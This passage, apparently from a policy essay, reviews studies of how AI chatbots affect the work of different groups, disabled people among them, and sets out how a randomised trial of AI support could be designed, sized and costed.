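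Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how using GPT-4 affected the work of 758 management consultants. On tasks that GPT-4 did well, consultants with below-average scores improved by 43 percent and those above average by 17 percent. On a business problem designed for the AI to get wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

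Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

These experiments used AI models that are now several years old. Newer models make fewer errors, so they should do more to even out results between people on the same tasks. But people also give them harder tasks, where errors are more difficult to spot.

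None of these papers reports results by disability, although some participants must have been disabled. The results may not apply to disabled people in general, because a disability can limit someone's ability to do a task without limiting their ability to judge the result. A dyslexic lawyer may spell badly but notice at once when a chatbot gets the law wrong. She has a low s for written work and a low m in the formula, so she gains a lot and risks little. A blind person who asks what is in a photo also has a low s, but may have a high m. Someone with an intellectual disability who asks for legal advice may also have a low s and a high m, and could gain or lose more than anyone, depending on whether the tool is reliable.

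One small experiment did focus on disabled people. In 2024 JiWoong Jang and colleagues had 11 autistic adults ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 and a person posing as a chatbot about their own difficulties at work. The participants strongly preferred the real chatbot's advice, but a coach who specialises in helping autistic job-seekers considered some of it questionable. The experiment did not measure what happened when people followed the advice at work.

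### Does equal provision close the gap?

The University of Sheffield provided Google's Gemini chatbot to its students, but only 8 percent of the disabled students surveyed by Zhao and colleagues used it to support their learning, while 52 percent used ChatGPT. Many had started with ChatGPT and stayed with it. Some hesitated or refused to use AI because they feared breaking university rules. Clear permission might help these students more than a subscription would.

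Older experiments with computers also give reason for caution. Robert Fairlie and Jonathan Robinson studied 1,123 Californian schoolchildren who had no computer at home, and gave free computers to a randomly chosen half. Those children spent more time on computers, but their grades and test scores did not improve. AI could have a larger effect, because a chatbot can explain algebra to a child, which a laptop alone does not do.

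Neither example shows whether giving everyone AI would narrow the gap between disabled and non-disabled people. The Sheffield survey had no non-disabled students to compare, and the Californian experiment did not involve AI. The change in the gap depends on how much each group gains:

Change in gap = gain of non-disabled people − gain of disabled people

A trial that includes only disabled people can't show whether AI narrows the gap between them and non-disabled people. Suppose disabled people score 50 on a test of everyday tasks and non-disabled people score 60. If free AI raises the scores to 58 and 65, the gap shrinks from 10 to 7. If it raises them to 53 and 68, the gap grows to 15. The trial would count as a success in both cases, because disabled people's scores rose.

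### A trial that could settle it

The Department for Business and Trade came close to running a randomised trial. It gave about 300 of its 1,000 Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. If it had also randomly chosen 300 staff without licences and measured the work of both groups, any large difference would probably have been due to Copilot. But it could not have learned much about neurodivergent staff, because if they made up 15 percent of each group, there would have been only 45 in each.

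A better trial would randomly divide volunteers into four groups. The first would get a year's AI subscription, plus a suitable device and internet connection for anyone who lacked them. The second would get accessible training, the third would get both, and the fourth would get no extra support until the year was over. Comparing the groups would show whether money or knowledge was the bigger obstacle, and whether each kind of support helped more when combined with the other. Because the fourth group could still use free chatbots, the trial would measure the value of extra support rather than of AI itself.

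The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect:

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

N is the total number of participants, and d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect when there is none to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, a gain of 3 marks is a d of 0.2, and detecting it takes about 780 people.

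Finding out whether poorer disabled people gain 3 marks more or less than richer ones takes four times as many participants, about 3,100, because researchers must estimate two effects and compare them. Adding the same number of non-disabled people would also allow a comparison by disability and bring the total to about 6,300. Even this trial would be too small to give reliable results for many separate groups. With 300 blind participants, for example, it could reliably detect only gains of about 5 marks or more.

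How researchers recruit participants matters as much as how many they recruit. Advertising online would miss the people most likely to need a device. Researchers could instead write to a random sample of addresses, offer home visits and let people take part in sign language or with a supporter.

Researchers should use measured gains as their main results. Participants could do everyday tasks, such as answering an official letter, and markers who did not know each person's group could score their work. With permission, researchers could also obtain students' marks, workers' earnings from tax records and patients' missed appointments. They should still ask about satisfaction and time saved, because comparing these answers with the measured results would show how far to trust the many studies that rely only on self-reports.

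Researchers would have to count everyone they offered support to, including people who never used it. Suppose AI raises the score of anyone who uses it by 10 marks, but 90 percent of richer participants use it and only 60 percent of poorer ones do. The average gain is then 9 marks for the richer group and 6 for the poorer group. Comparing only the people who used AI would show a gain of 10 marks in both groups, even though the offer had widened the gap between them by 3 marks.

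A year's subscription at £20 a month for half of 6,300 people would cost about £760,000. That is less than a fifth of annual Disabled Students' Allowance spending on spelling and grammar software before the government stopped funding that software. Devices, training and home visits would add a good deal to the cost.
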